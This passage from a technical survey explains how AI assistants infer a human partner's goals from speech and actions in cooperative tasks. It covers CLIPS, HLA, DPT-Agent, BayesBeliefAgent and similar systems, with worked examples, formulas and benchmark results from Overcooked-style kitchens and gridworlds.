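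1. The human has a goal and works out a joint plan for reaching it, which covers the assistant's actions as well as their own. The plan is only roughly optimal and follows the Boltzmann formula.
2. The human carries out their own part and expects the assistant to carry out the rest.
3. Now and then the human speaks. They look ahead in the plan and pick out the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door, but not walking. They then choose a few of these at random, because long instructions take effort.
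4. They put the chosen actions into ordinary words.

CLIPS uses a language model only for the last step, and never asks it what the human wants. It gives the language model a command in formal notation, along with some examples of commands and their English versions, and reads off the probability of the human's exact words. Many commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds them up:

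$$P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_\theta) = \sum_c P(u_t \mid c)\, P(c \mid s_t, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $u_t$ is what the human said, $c$ is a possible command and $\pi_\theta$ is the joint plan for goal $\theta$. The belief update then has the same form as in the kitchen:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi_\theta)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_\theta)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. At steps where the human says nothing, CLIPS leaves out the last factor.

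Because the human mentions only part of the plan, CLIPS doesn't assume an instruction is complete. In one test problem, the human asks for a red key but needs two red keys to reach the red gem. Suppose the human is equally likely to give any of the possible summaries of the plan. A plan that needs two keys has three summaries: one key, the other key, or both. Two of the three mention a single key, so the request has a likelihood of 2/3 under this plan, compared with 1 under a plan that needs only one key. The human's movements towards the red gem easily outweigh this small difference. CLIPS fetched both keys, while an assistant that took the request literally did not.

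CLIPS also accounts for differences between people. It includes 33 values of the rationality parameter $\beta$ and, in the gridworld, four ways the human might weigh their own effort against the robot's. Without these weightings, someone who preferred the robot to do more of the work might seem to be pursuing a different goal.

### Why the assistant should ignore its own moves

In Ying and colleagues' model, the observer assumes that both players are following the team's plan, so it treats both players' actions as evidence of the goal. An assistant that did the same would wrongly count its own actions as evidence, since it chose them without knowing the goal.

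Suppose the assistant in the kitchen chops an onion on a hunch after the partner has chopped the lettuce, before anyone has spoken. If it now interprets its own action as if the partner had planned it, the likelihoods are 0.45 for Alice Soup, 0.10 for Bob Soup and 0.45 for Cathy Soup. Its belief in Alice Soup rises from 0.45 to

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.45}{0.45 \times 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.45} = 0.69$$

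The assistant has made a guess and then treated that guess as evidence that it was right, although the partner has done nothing in the meantime. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has stood still so far. If it treats its own inaction as part of the human's plan, it may conclude that the human has a goal that needs no help, which gives it a reason to keep standing still.

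They remove the error with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Writing $\mathrm{do}(a^R)$ instead of $a^R$ marks the action as set from outside, so it carries no information about its usual causes. In the calculation, this means leaving out the likelihood of the assistant's own action. The assistant's belief in Alice Soup then stays at 0.45 after it chops the onion.

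The assistant can still learn from how the partner responds after its action changes the state of the kitchen. This response is evidence like any other, so if the partner throws the onion away, Alice Soup becomes less likely.

### Acting without settling on one goal

CLIPS doesn't pick the most likely goal and work towards it. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the goals it considers plausible:

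$$a^R_t = \arg\min_{a} \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\, C_\theta(s_t, a)$$

Here $C_\theta(s_t, a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $\theta$ if the assistant starts with action $a$. The formula does not include the value of learning more about the goal, so CLIPS never asks a question.

An assistant can be much surer of what to do than of what its partner wants. In the kitchen, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.79 to Bob Soup, but a probability of 0.96 to the soup needing a tomato, because Cathy Soup needs one too. It can therefore start chopping the tomato while still unsure which soup its partner wants.

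One of the gridworld problems has the same structure. The human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors, and both the blue and the green gem are plausible goals. Only one of the doors leads to both gems. CLIPS unlocks that door, and most people who saw the problem also recommended this.

The researchers compared minimising expected cost with a rule that draws a goal at random, weighted by the assistant's belief, and follows the best plan for it. The random rule is riskier in a game where each key works only once, because the quickest route to one gem can make another unreachable. But in the only gridworld problem where CLIPS inferred the goal wrongly, the random rule sometimes led to the right help, while minimising expected cost failed.

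### How well CLIPS did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems with four possible gems, and on 25 problems in a virtual household with 6 to 12 possible goals. In a typical household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. For the gridworld, 100 people judged the same situations, working through 15 problems each. They marked which gems the human might want and which keys or doors the robot should help with.

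The comparison assistants included versions of CLIPS that used only the human's words or only their actions. The others were a literal assistant, which carried out the instruction without considering the human's goal, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's GPT-4 with image input.

| | Probability of the true goal, gridworld | Probability of the true goal, household | Length of plan compared with CLIPS, gridworld | Length of plan compared with CLIPS, household |
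|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant | – | – | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

A perfect score was impossible because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal. When choosing which keys and doors to help with, CLIPS was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the average human rater. Its judgments about how to help had a correlation of 0.96 with the raters' average.

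This is strong evidence that words and actions together identify a partner's goal better than either does alone. In the gridworld, actions alone were barely better than guessing among four gems, yet adding them to the words raised the probability of the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. The size of the gain depends on the problems, though, and the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous or incomplete. The human CLIPS helped was also simulated and followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, while the real people in the study only watched and gave advice.

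CLIPS would be hard to use in a bigger game. It checks every goal, plan and command one by one, which works for 12 goals but not for the $10^{400}$ possible houses in the Minecraft game. The researchers also had to decide by hand which actions a speaker would consider worth mentioning.

### How newer language models do

The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested a preview version from November 2023, giving it the rules and a single picture of the game but no worked examples. Its written answers show that it often misread the picture, referring to keys and doors that didn't exist and failing to identify which doors stood in front of which gems. But it did recognise that the human needed a key of the right colour to open a door. Its low score therefore probably reflects errors in reading the picture more than an inability to infer what somebody wants.

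Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, removed this obstacle by describing the grid in text. Their Instruction Inference Task has 20 problems on grids adapted from those of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Eight of the instructions are clear, six are incomplete (they leave out something the assistant needs to know) and six are ambiguous (they have more than one plausible reading). The assistant has to name the gem and describe what it will do and what the human will do next.

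The researchers tested three language models with two kinds of prompt. The short prompt had two worked problems and gave almost the same information that 52 students received. The long prompt had seven examples with step-by-step reasoning, plus extra rules, including one to infer the desired gem from the human's movements and words.

| | Correct gem, short prompt | Correct gem, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
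| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

With the long prompt, the two stronger models did about as well as the students. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the students had only the information in the short prompt, and the models did clearly worse with that prompt. There were also only 20 problems, so the gap between 85 and 80 percent is a single problem.

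Some of the errors involve difficulties that CLIPS was designed to handle. In one problem, the human asks for a red key, but two red doors block the way to the gem. With either prompt, DeepSeek-R1 fetched only the nearest key and wrongly stated that walls made the other unreachable. In another problem, there are two blue doors, and the human's movements show which one they mean. DeepSeek-R1 with the short prompt unlocked the wrong door, as did a few of the students.

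The students found a different problem hardest, and only 56 percent of them identified the right gem. In it, the human asks for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one. There are two red keys, one of them behind a blue door. The human is getting the blue key for a later door and wants the robot to fetch the red key that it can already reach, but some students concluded that the human wanted the one behind the blue door. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both solved this problem with the long prompt.

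The models also judged whether each instruction was clear. With the long prompt, GPT-4o recognised all 12 unclear instructions but also labelled 5 of the 8 clear ones as unclear. An assistant that asked a question whenever it judged an instruction unclear would ask too often.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on a related problem in which the partner says nothing, so the helper has to keep guessing the goal from the partner's actions while helping. In a gridworld where the partner wants to bring two coloured blocks together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved no time. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up a block. They did better in a virtual household, where GPT-5.2 made the partner 9.4 percent faster and Gemini-3-Flash 17.7 percent. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning because the helper had to act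 in real time.

Much smaller models did better after training for this task with the researchers' method, MindZero. The model proposes several possible goals $m_i$ and gives each a probability $q_i$. Its reward is

$$R = \sum_i q_i \left[\log P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i) + \log P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum is large when the model gives high probability to goals that are plausible beforehand and would explain the partner's actions $a_{1:t}$. The second part is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals. For any list of goals, the total of the two is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. Training therefore teaches the model to do inverse planning in a single step, without needing labels for the partner's true goal.

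The trained models made the partner 23 to 25 percent faster in the gridworld and up to 19 percent faster in the household. Limiting the best household model to one guess at a time reduced its gain from 19.1 to 10.3 percent, and removing the reward for spreading probability reduced it to 5.2 percent. In a test with 12 people, the trained model made them 19.7 percent faster and Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4 percent faster, but the difference was not significant. A large general model can therefore be a useful helper without special training, at least in the household. The gridworld result shows that such a model also needs to keep its beliefs steady.

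### Working out the intention before planning

A language model can act on an instruction directly, or it can first state the person's likely intention. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*. In their main example, a person who is tidying a room says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The request doesn't specify an object, but the person has just put several books into a box, so they probably want a book.

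The researchers used HandMeThat, a set of household problems in text form with four levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1:** The instruction is clear.
- **Level 2:** The person's earlier actions reveal what they mean.
- **Level 3:** The assistant also has to consider why the person chose these words. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, which is on the sofa, someone who wanted the coat wouldn't need to mention the sofa.
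- **Level 4:** The available information doesn't settle the matter, so the assistant has to rely on what people usually want.

They trained small neural networks with about 5 million parameters and tested GPT-4 Turbo with detailed prompts. The table shows how often each approach succeeded.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, straight to action | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
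| Small network, specific task first | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| Small network, wider aim and then task | 72% | 74% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, straight to action | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, specific task first | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Identifying the specific task first, such as handing over a particular book, helped the network wherever the instruction was unclear. Also identifying the person's wider aim, such as putting all the books in the box, helped only at Level 4 and made the network worse at Level 1, where the instruction already contained all the necessary information.

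The small networks beat people at Levels 3 and 4. They had trained on many problems from the same generator, so they could learn which requests it tends to produce. This helps when a problem gives too little information to identify the intention, but the advantage wouldn't necessarily carry over to a real home. The training also required the benchmark to supply the correct intention for every problem, and such labels are usually unavailable in a home.

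### Using words as the starting belief

In the kitchen, the assistant saw the lettuce before it heard the sentence, but it would have reached the same beliefs if it had heard the sentence first. The words alone support probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, and updating these on the lettuce gives Bob Soup a probability of 0.79.

*Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes TALP, a system that forms a starting belief about the partner's intention from what the partner says, then updates it from the partner's actions. TALP has a fixed list of possible intentions, each with a short text description. When the partner says something, a language model compares the sentence with each description. TALP rescales the similarity scores to add up to 1 and uses them as the starting belief. To estimate how likely an action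 is under each intention, the researchers train a varied group of simulated partners with that intention and combine them into one average partner.

TALP also handles uncertainty differently from CLIPS. At first it follows a cautious policy that works reasonably well with any partner. It keeps track of the entropy of its belief,

$$H = -\sum_\theta b_t(\theta) \log b_t(\theta)$$

which is highest when all the intentions are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the kitchen, with natural logarithms, the entropy starts at 1.10, falls to 0.95 after the lettuce and to 0.62 after the request for a tomato. Once the entropy falls below a chosen threshold, TALP commits to the most likely intention and switches to a policy designed for it.

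In Overcooked, TALP earned an average reward of 43.9 without words, 45.4 with a vague description of the intention and 49.2 with a precise one. The best of three earlier methods earned 39.1 without words. A precise description made one of these methods slightly better and the other two slightly worse, so the benefit depends on how a system uses the words. The short paper reports no tests with people.

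The similarity score is a weak point because it doesn't measure how likely someone with a given intention is to say the sentence. "Go to the bottom left" closely resembles a description of that destination, but "One more", the request in Liu and colleagues' tomato example, doesn't resemble a description of any goal. CLIPS avoids this problem by deriving the words from a plan, but it requires far more computation.

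### When nobody has listed the goals

All of these methods except MindZero and the systems that go directly from words to actions need a set of possible goals or tasks. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) extends the assistance game to cases where nobody has specified that set. The hidden quantity is a changing set of goals in ordinary language, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", later specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and then add that it must contain no dairy. Once an item is in the basket, buying it is no longer a goal.

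Their assistant, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each piece of conversation, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. In one version, the language model repeatedly compares two sets and judges which fits the conversation better. A clear win adds 2 points to a set's score, and a tie in which both fit adds 1. Losses work the same way. GOOD then estimates how often the set would win:

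$$\text{estimated win rate} = \frac{w + 1}{w + l + 2}$$

Here $w$ and $l$ are the points for wins and losses. GOOD acts on a set only if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is no more than 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since they give 7/8 (about 0.88), while two wins give only 5/6 (about 0.83).

The researchers compared GOOD with an assistant that used the same language model and read the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. Language models played the users, who were ten shoppers and four people wanting help from a household robot. Human raters scored the shopping baskets at 75 percent with GOOD and 65 percent without it. For the robot, the scores were 63 and 44 percent. Without a list of goals, the robot often got stuck in long conversations and repeated useless actions.

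GOOD learns only from conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses the partner's actions. In its cooking task, the human says something vague, such as wanting a sweet breakfast, and starts to cook. The system, BALI, uses a language model to propose dishes that fit both the words and the actions. It then looks a few steps ahead, scoring each possible step by how well it fits the proposed dishes and the stated preferences, and takes the first step of the best sequence.

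The experiment used 967 simulated cooking sessions, averaging about 23 steps, in which the human made one of 30 recipes. The table gives the average number of unnecessary steps the robot caused when it couldn't ask questions.

| | Robot doesn't know the recipes | Robot knows the 30 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Words only, small language model | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Words only, GOOD | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 2.1 |
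| Words and actions, BALI | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The comparison with the words-only systems exaggerates the value of combining the two sources, because those systems don't look ahead when choosing a step. The actions-only systems do, so they are a fairer comparison. Adding words to actions makes little difference when the robot has a recipe list, but more than halves the number of mistakes when it doesn't. Without the list, many possible dishes fit the partner's first few actions, and even a vague preference rules out a lot of them.

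The improvement came from BALI including the right dish among its top few guesses more often. The right dish was in its top three 98 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for GOOD, so a step that suited several of its guesses was usually useful. BALI's first guess was only slightly more accurate, at 57.5 percent compared with 56.7 percent for GOOD. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The researchers also tried BALI on a real robot arm with three people from their research group, and it took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

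## Language-model teammates that must answer in real time

Overcooked players make about three moves a second, or about 40 in the time Ghose and colleagues' robot arm needed for a single step. A language model that interprets a request carefully may not answer until the soup has burned or the partner has chopped the tomato themselves. A smaller model answers sooner but misinterprets more requests.

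Liu and colleagues designed the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), which they released in December 2023, to get both careful interpretation and quick action. It has three parts that run at different speeds:

- **Slow Mind** is a large language model, GPT-3.5. It interprets each new request, writes chat messages and checks from time to time whether the assistant has completed the request.
- **Fast Mind** is a smaller language model, a compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It chooses the assistant's next step from a list of 21, such as "chop lettuce" or "cook Bob Soup".
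- **Executor** is a script that turns the chosen step into single moves and finds a path through the kitchen.

### Acting before the interpretation arrives

Slow Mind interprets each request only once, using the earlier requests and the current state of the kitchen. Suppose the order list shows Alice Soup and then David Soup, and the human partner says, "Cook the first soup on the orders." Slow Mind passes "Cook Alice Soup" to Fast Mind, which then doesn't have to work out which soup comes first.

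Fast Mind doesn't wait for this. What it works from changes as the request is processed:

1. Both models receive a new request at the same moment. Fast Mind starts choosing steps from the partner's exact words, a record of recent actions and a list of the steps that are currently possible.
2. When the interpretation arrives, it replaces the partner's words in Fast Mind's instructions.
3. When Slow Mind judges that the request is complete, Fast Mind works from Slow Mind's chat messages instead. This helps keep the assistant's actions consistent with what it has just told its partner.

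The assistant can do the right thing from the start if the request is clear, but it may begin with the wrong step if the request is ambiguous and have to change course once it has the interpretation. In a kitchen, this usually wastes a few seconds. Acting before then would be riskier in Doors, Keys and Gems, where some mistakes are irreversible.

Small language models also tend to choose poor steps when nobody is telling them what to do. HLA therefore scores each possible step $a$ in state $s$ by combining the model's preference with a value that the researchers set by hand:

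$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s) + \alpha V(a \mid s)$$

Here $P_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability Fast Mind assigns to the step, and $V$ is how much the step contributes to the game score. The weight $\alpha$ is small while a request is outstanding and larger once it is complete. The assistant takes the step with the highest score.

Suppose the partner in the example kitchen has asked for a tomato while an earlier soup is ready to serve. Fast Mind assigns a probability of 0.6 to chopping the tomato and 0.3 to serving the soup, and the values of these actions are 0 and 1, respectively. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, chopping scores −0.51 and serving −0.70, so the assistant chops the tomato. With $\alpha$ at 2, serving scores 0.80, so the assistant serves the soup first.

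### How well the three parts worked together

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now far behind the best models, so HLA's results are mainly useful for comparing the parts of its design. Liu and colleagues tested HLA against three versions of it, each missing one part.

After receiving a request, HLA took 1.07 seconds on average to choose a step. The large model alone took 4.16 seconds, long enough for a human player to make about 12 moves, and the small model alone took 2.30 seconds. But HLA's time is the time Fast Mind needed, and Fast Mind can start from the partner's unprocessed words, so it measures how soon the assistant starts acting, which may be before it has interpreted the request.

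For single moves, HLA took 0.08 seconds and the next fastest version took 0.28, which is 3.5 times as long. Liu and colleagues overstate the difference by calling it an order of magnitude. The version without the script, in which the small model had to choose every move, took 0.71 seconds per move and often got stuck.

The researchers then wrote three kinds of requests, ten of each. Some specified quantities, such as "Chop 3 Lettuce." Others were hints, such as a warning that an order would soon expire. The rest referred back to an earlier request, like the "one more" that followed the three chopped tomatoes. They tried each request five times and counted it as a success if the assistant carried it out within 60 seconds at least three times. The table also gives the average completion time, with each failed request counted as 60 seconds.

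| | Quantities | Hints | Ambiguous references |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 100%, 13 s | 90%, 17 s | 70%, 28 s |
| Large model and script | 40%, 47 s | 60%, 40 s | 70%, 40 s |
| Small model and script | 60%, 40 s | 60%, 33 s | 30%, 50 s |
| HLA without the interpretation stage | 80%, 22 s | 80%, 22 s | 60%, 41 s |
| HLA with interpretation merged into the chat stage | 50%, 35 s | 50%, 37 s | 50%, 44 s |

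The large model alone succeeded with as many ambiguous references as HLA, but its successful requests took about 31 seconds, compared with about 14 for HLA.

Without the interpretation stage, only one or two fewer requests out of ten succeeded in each group. For ambiguous references, the stage mainly improved speed, as successful requests took about 28 seconds without it instead of 14. Merging interpretation with chat and the completion check was worse than having no interpretation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did each job less well, and more slowly, when it had to do all of them at once. With only ten requests in each group, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

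Sixty volunteers also played with the assistants, 15 on each of four maps. After practising, each played one scored round with each assistant.

| Map | Large model and script | Small model and script | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

Averaged over the maps, HLA scored 42 percent more than the small model and 67 percent more than the large one, which Liu and colleagues summarise as roughly 50 percent higher scores. Its advantage was greatest on Partition, where a wall separates the players and neither can finish an order alone, and on Quick, which has more orders at once and faster play.

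The large model's slowness was clearest when soup was ready. Only 27 percent of its attempts to serve a dish were useful, compared with 85 percent for the small model and 100 percent for HLA. A step can become useless because the kitchen changes while the model is still choosing it. The volunteers even preferred communicating with the small model, mainly because the large one took so long to respond.

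### Letting fixed rules play while the model thinks

HLA still depends on a language model for every step. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested how well language models could play without any such division of labour. Each model played alone in a difficult version of Overcooked in which players make burgers. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but rarely scored. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than many of the smaller models. All the models scored lower than a finite-state machine, which follows fixed rules for each situation.

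The researchers therefore gave the finite-state machine control of the character in their own system, DPT-Agent. In the background, a language model does three jobs:

- It reads the history of the game and describes the human's habits and apparent plans.
- It compares this description with the score and writes guidelines for the assistant's own behaviour.
- It writes code that changes the finite-state machine's rules to match.

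If the model takes a long time to respond, the assistant keeps playing by its existing rules. The human doesn't have to give instructions, because the model can infer their intention from their actions.

In tests of 16 language models and settings with simple scripted partners, DPT-Agent scored 46.6 on average, while ReAct and Reflexion, two standard ways of organising a language-model agent, scored 13.4 and 15.2. Slow reasoning models gained the most. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 55 with DPT-Agent and −43 with ReAct. Scores can be negative because players lose points for missed orders.

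Little of this gain came from inferring the partner's intention, since DPT-Agent still averaged 43.7 without the module that does this. The module may have helped more when the partners were people. A study with 71 students produced 68 valid sets of results. All the assistants in it used GPT-4o-mini and acted through a finite-state machine.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 |
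| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without the inference module | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

The inference module added about 8 points on each map. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the standard errors of the two versions' scores were between 5 and 8 points, so the benefit could be much smaller. On the second map, the students ranked the version without the module higher for cooperation and overall. That version did slightly more of the work, and the researchers suggest people may prefer a partner who does more.

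### When there is time to think

Language-model teammates face obstacles besides speed. In *Collab-Overcooked*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a kitchen where the time limit counts game steps instead of seconds, so models aren't penalized for responding slowly. Two cooks, both run by the same model, work in separate areas joined by a counter. One has the ingredients, chopping board and blender, and the other has the pot, oven and serving hatch. Only one knows the recipe, so they have to exchange information as well as food.

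To measure cooperation, the researchers compared each cook's actions with the correct sequences for the dish. The score for one correct sequence is

$$\text{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m + \beta^2 n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions in the correct sequence, $n$ is the number the cook has taken, and $D$ is the number of correct actions the cook has completed in order. The parameter $\beta$, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann formula, sets the penalty for unnecessary actions. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.95 and used whichever correct sequence gave the highest score.

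If a cook has correctly taken the first two of four actions, the cook's score is 0.66. Taking the correct third action raises it to 0.85, while an unnecessary action lowers it to 0.57. A request for help counts as correct if the requested action would raise the other cook's score, and a response counts as correct if it does raise the score.

The 30 dishes covered six levels of difficulty, and each level required more joint actions than the one before. The table shows how often the two best models finished the dish.

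| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

Ten people who tried the same tasks did almost perfectly at every level. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. A cook that asked for the wrong thing usually got a wrong response too, so failing to ask correctly was the main bottleneck.

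The models handled the first joint action well but did worse on later ones. Sun and colleagues rewrote the recipes so that every line described a single action. This helped, but the models still got worse as the dish progressed. When the researchers moved a later action to the beginning, the models did much better at it. This suggests that the models could handle the individual actions and mostly had trouble keeping track of their place in the recipe.

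These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test also leaves out part of the assistant's problem, because the cook with the recipe is another model with a fixed goal. But the test shows that an assistant may respond well to its partner and still fail to tell them that it needs a plate, a weakness that instruction-following tests would miss.

### Guessing how deeply the partner reasons

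Two cooks who both know the goal can still collide at the pot if each expects the other to step aside, or both wait if each expects the other to go first. Which happens depends on how much each cook reasons about the other.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, classify players by how deeply they reason about their partner. A player at depth 0 treats the partner as part of the surroundings. A player at depth 1 assumes the partner is at depth 0, predicts the partner's action and chooses the best response to it. A player at depth 2 assumes the partner is at depth 1. The assumptions at depths 1 and 2 are right only if the partner reasons exactly one level less deeply than the player.

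The first test of this was a simple game in which two players repeatedly choose A or B, and each earns 5 points when their choices differ. The game starts with both making the same choice. If both players are at depth 1, each expects the other to switch, so neither does. They scored 0 out of a possible 75 after 15 rounds. Players whose depths differed by one scored 75, because one switched and the other stayed.

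The same happened in Overcooked, in a symmetrical kitchen that made it hard to decide who should go first. Pairs whose depths differed by one took about 44 to 51 steps on average to finish a soup, while other pairs took 84 to 100. Failures were recorded as 100 steps, which was the limit. Thinking more deeply didn't help by itself, since two players at depth 2 took 84 steps.

To fix the mismatch, the researchers built an assistant that estimates its partner's depth during the game. It predicts what a partner at depth 0, 1 or 2 would do next, then compares the three predictions with what the partner does. In one version, each depth $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which changes after every action:

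$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{-\ell_k}$$

The loss $\ell_k$ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The weights start equal. If only the prediction for depth 0 is wrong, that depth's share of the total weight falls from 0.33 to 0.16, and each of the others rises to 0.42. The assistant then draws a prediction with probability proportional to its weight and responds to it. A second version always uses the depth with the fewest mistakes so far.

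With partners of fixed depth, the two versions needed about 44 to 58 steps in Overcooked. The second version usually adapted slightly faster, but it scored 0 in the A-or-B game when paired with a copy of itself. The version with random draws scored 64 to 68 when paired with a copy of itself, probably because the randomness stopped the two players from making the same change every time.

How much matching depths matters depends on the task. When the researchers added a third option to the simple game and made the language model's choices more random, most mismatched pairs did much better and most matched pairs did worse. All the partners were artificial, and people's choices may be less consistent than those of a simulated player with a fixed depth. That would make people's depth harder to estimate and perhaps less useful to know.

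### Knowing what the partner is doing but not acting on it

An assistant can also interpret its partner correctly and still carry on with an outdated plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this the belief-action gap. They measured how often an assistant correctly estimated what its partner was doing but chose or continued a task that didn't fit with the partner's, such as fetching a plate when the partner was already fetching one.

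In a comparison by its developers, BayesBeliefAgent estimated the partner's current task about as well as ProAgent, an earlier language-model assistant, but made better use of the estimate.

| | Open kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Kitchen with separated cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates, ProAgent | 78% | 71% | 60% |
| Correct estimates, BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Belief-action gap, ProAgent | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
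| Belief-action gap, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

BayesBeliefAgent uses inverse planning to track which task the partner is doing, such as chopping or washing plates, from a list the researchers wrote by hand. Tasks the partner has done often start with a higher probability. The agent sets the likelihood of each movement under a task to the probability that it would make the same movement if it were doing that task. This is convenient but may model people poorly, since they may move through a kitchen quite differently from the agent.

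A language model chooses the assistant's task. The assistant interrupts that task only when the partner's recent actions would be very unlikely under its current estimate of what the partner is doing. Suppose the assistant infers that its partner is chopping vegetables, so it goes to fetch a plate. The partner then takes two steps towards the plates. A cook who was chopping would take each step with probability 0.1, so the combined likelihood is 0.01. If the threshold is 0.05, the assistant stops and requests a new plan from the language model. After only one step, the likelihood would have been 0.1, and the assistant would have continued.

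To prevent unnecessary interruptions, the estimate must also have been stable and confident before the surprising actions, the assistant must be in the middle of a task, and some time must have passed since the last interruption. The assistant tests for a contradiction before updating its belief, because the update might shift the belief to a task that explains the new actions, which would hide the contradiction.

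With one group of partners in the open kitchen, this rule produced 2 new plans per game and an average reward of 1533. Replanning every ten steps produced 43 new plans and a reward of 1490. Using a separate language model to decide when to replan produced 119 new plans and a reward of 1480, and replanning whenever the partner finished a task or held a relevant item produced 169 new plans and a reward of 1510. The rewards are too close and too variable to show that any rule was better, but the first rule needed far fewer calls to the language model, which matters in a real-time game because each call takes time.

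In the same setting, the researchers tested two uses of the belief separately. Interrupting outdated tasks without telling the language model about the belief gave a reward of 1405. Telling the language model without interrupting gave 1190, and doing neither gave 1080. Interruption also did better in most other settings, though the differences were often small.

BayesBeliefAgent beat the other language-model assistants in nearly every setting, but the better of two specially trained reinforcement-learning assistants beat it in seven of nine settings. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made no consistent difference. Goel and colleagues conclude that the language model's choice of tasks remains a major bottleneck. They haven't tested the assistant with people.

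### Commercial teammates that take spoken orders

Game companies face the same conflict between speed and understanding, and they must also serve many players at once. Tencent, a Chinese company, has built a teammate called F.A.C.U.L. into its shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. Players can tell it to clear the second floor or take cover behind a particular tree, instead of picking "attack" or "defend" from a menu.

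*F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first uses speech recognition to turn the player's order into text. A small language model with 104 million parameters then splits the order into parts and identifies the action and target of each. If the model's confidence is high, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters interprets the order and writes a short program from ready-made actions such as moving, attacking and opening doors. Another component uses the player's position and the direction they are facing to find the object they mean.

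HLA sends every request to both of its models, whereas F.A.C.U.L. uses its larger model only when the smaller one is unsure. The smaller model's confidence therefore has to be low when it can't interpret an order. During training, the researchers gave it examples of orders it couldn't handle and rewarded it for spreading its probability evenly over the possible categories. With 25 categories, for instance, each would get 4 percent, well below any sensible threshold for acting.

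They tested the system on 2,550 orders from 100 game sessions.

| | Correct | Orders handled per second | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, simpler components only | 73.9% | 2,050 | 599 ms |
| Larger components only | 89.2% | 210 | 614 ms |
| F.A.C.U.L. | 87.2% | 916 | 613 ms |

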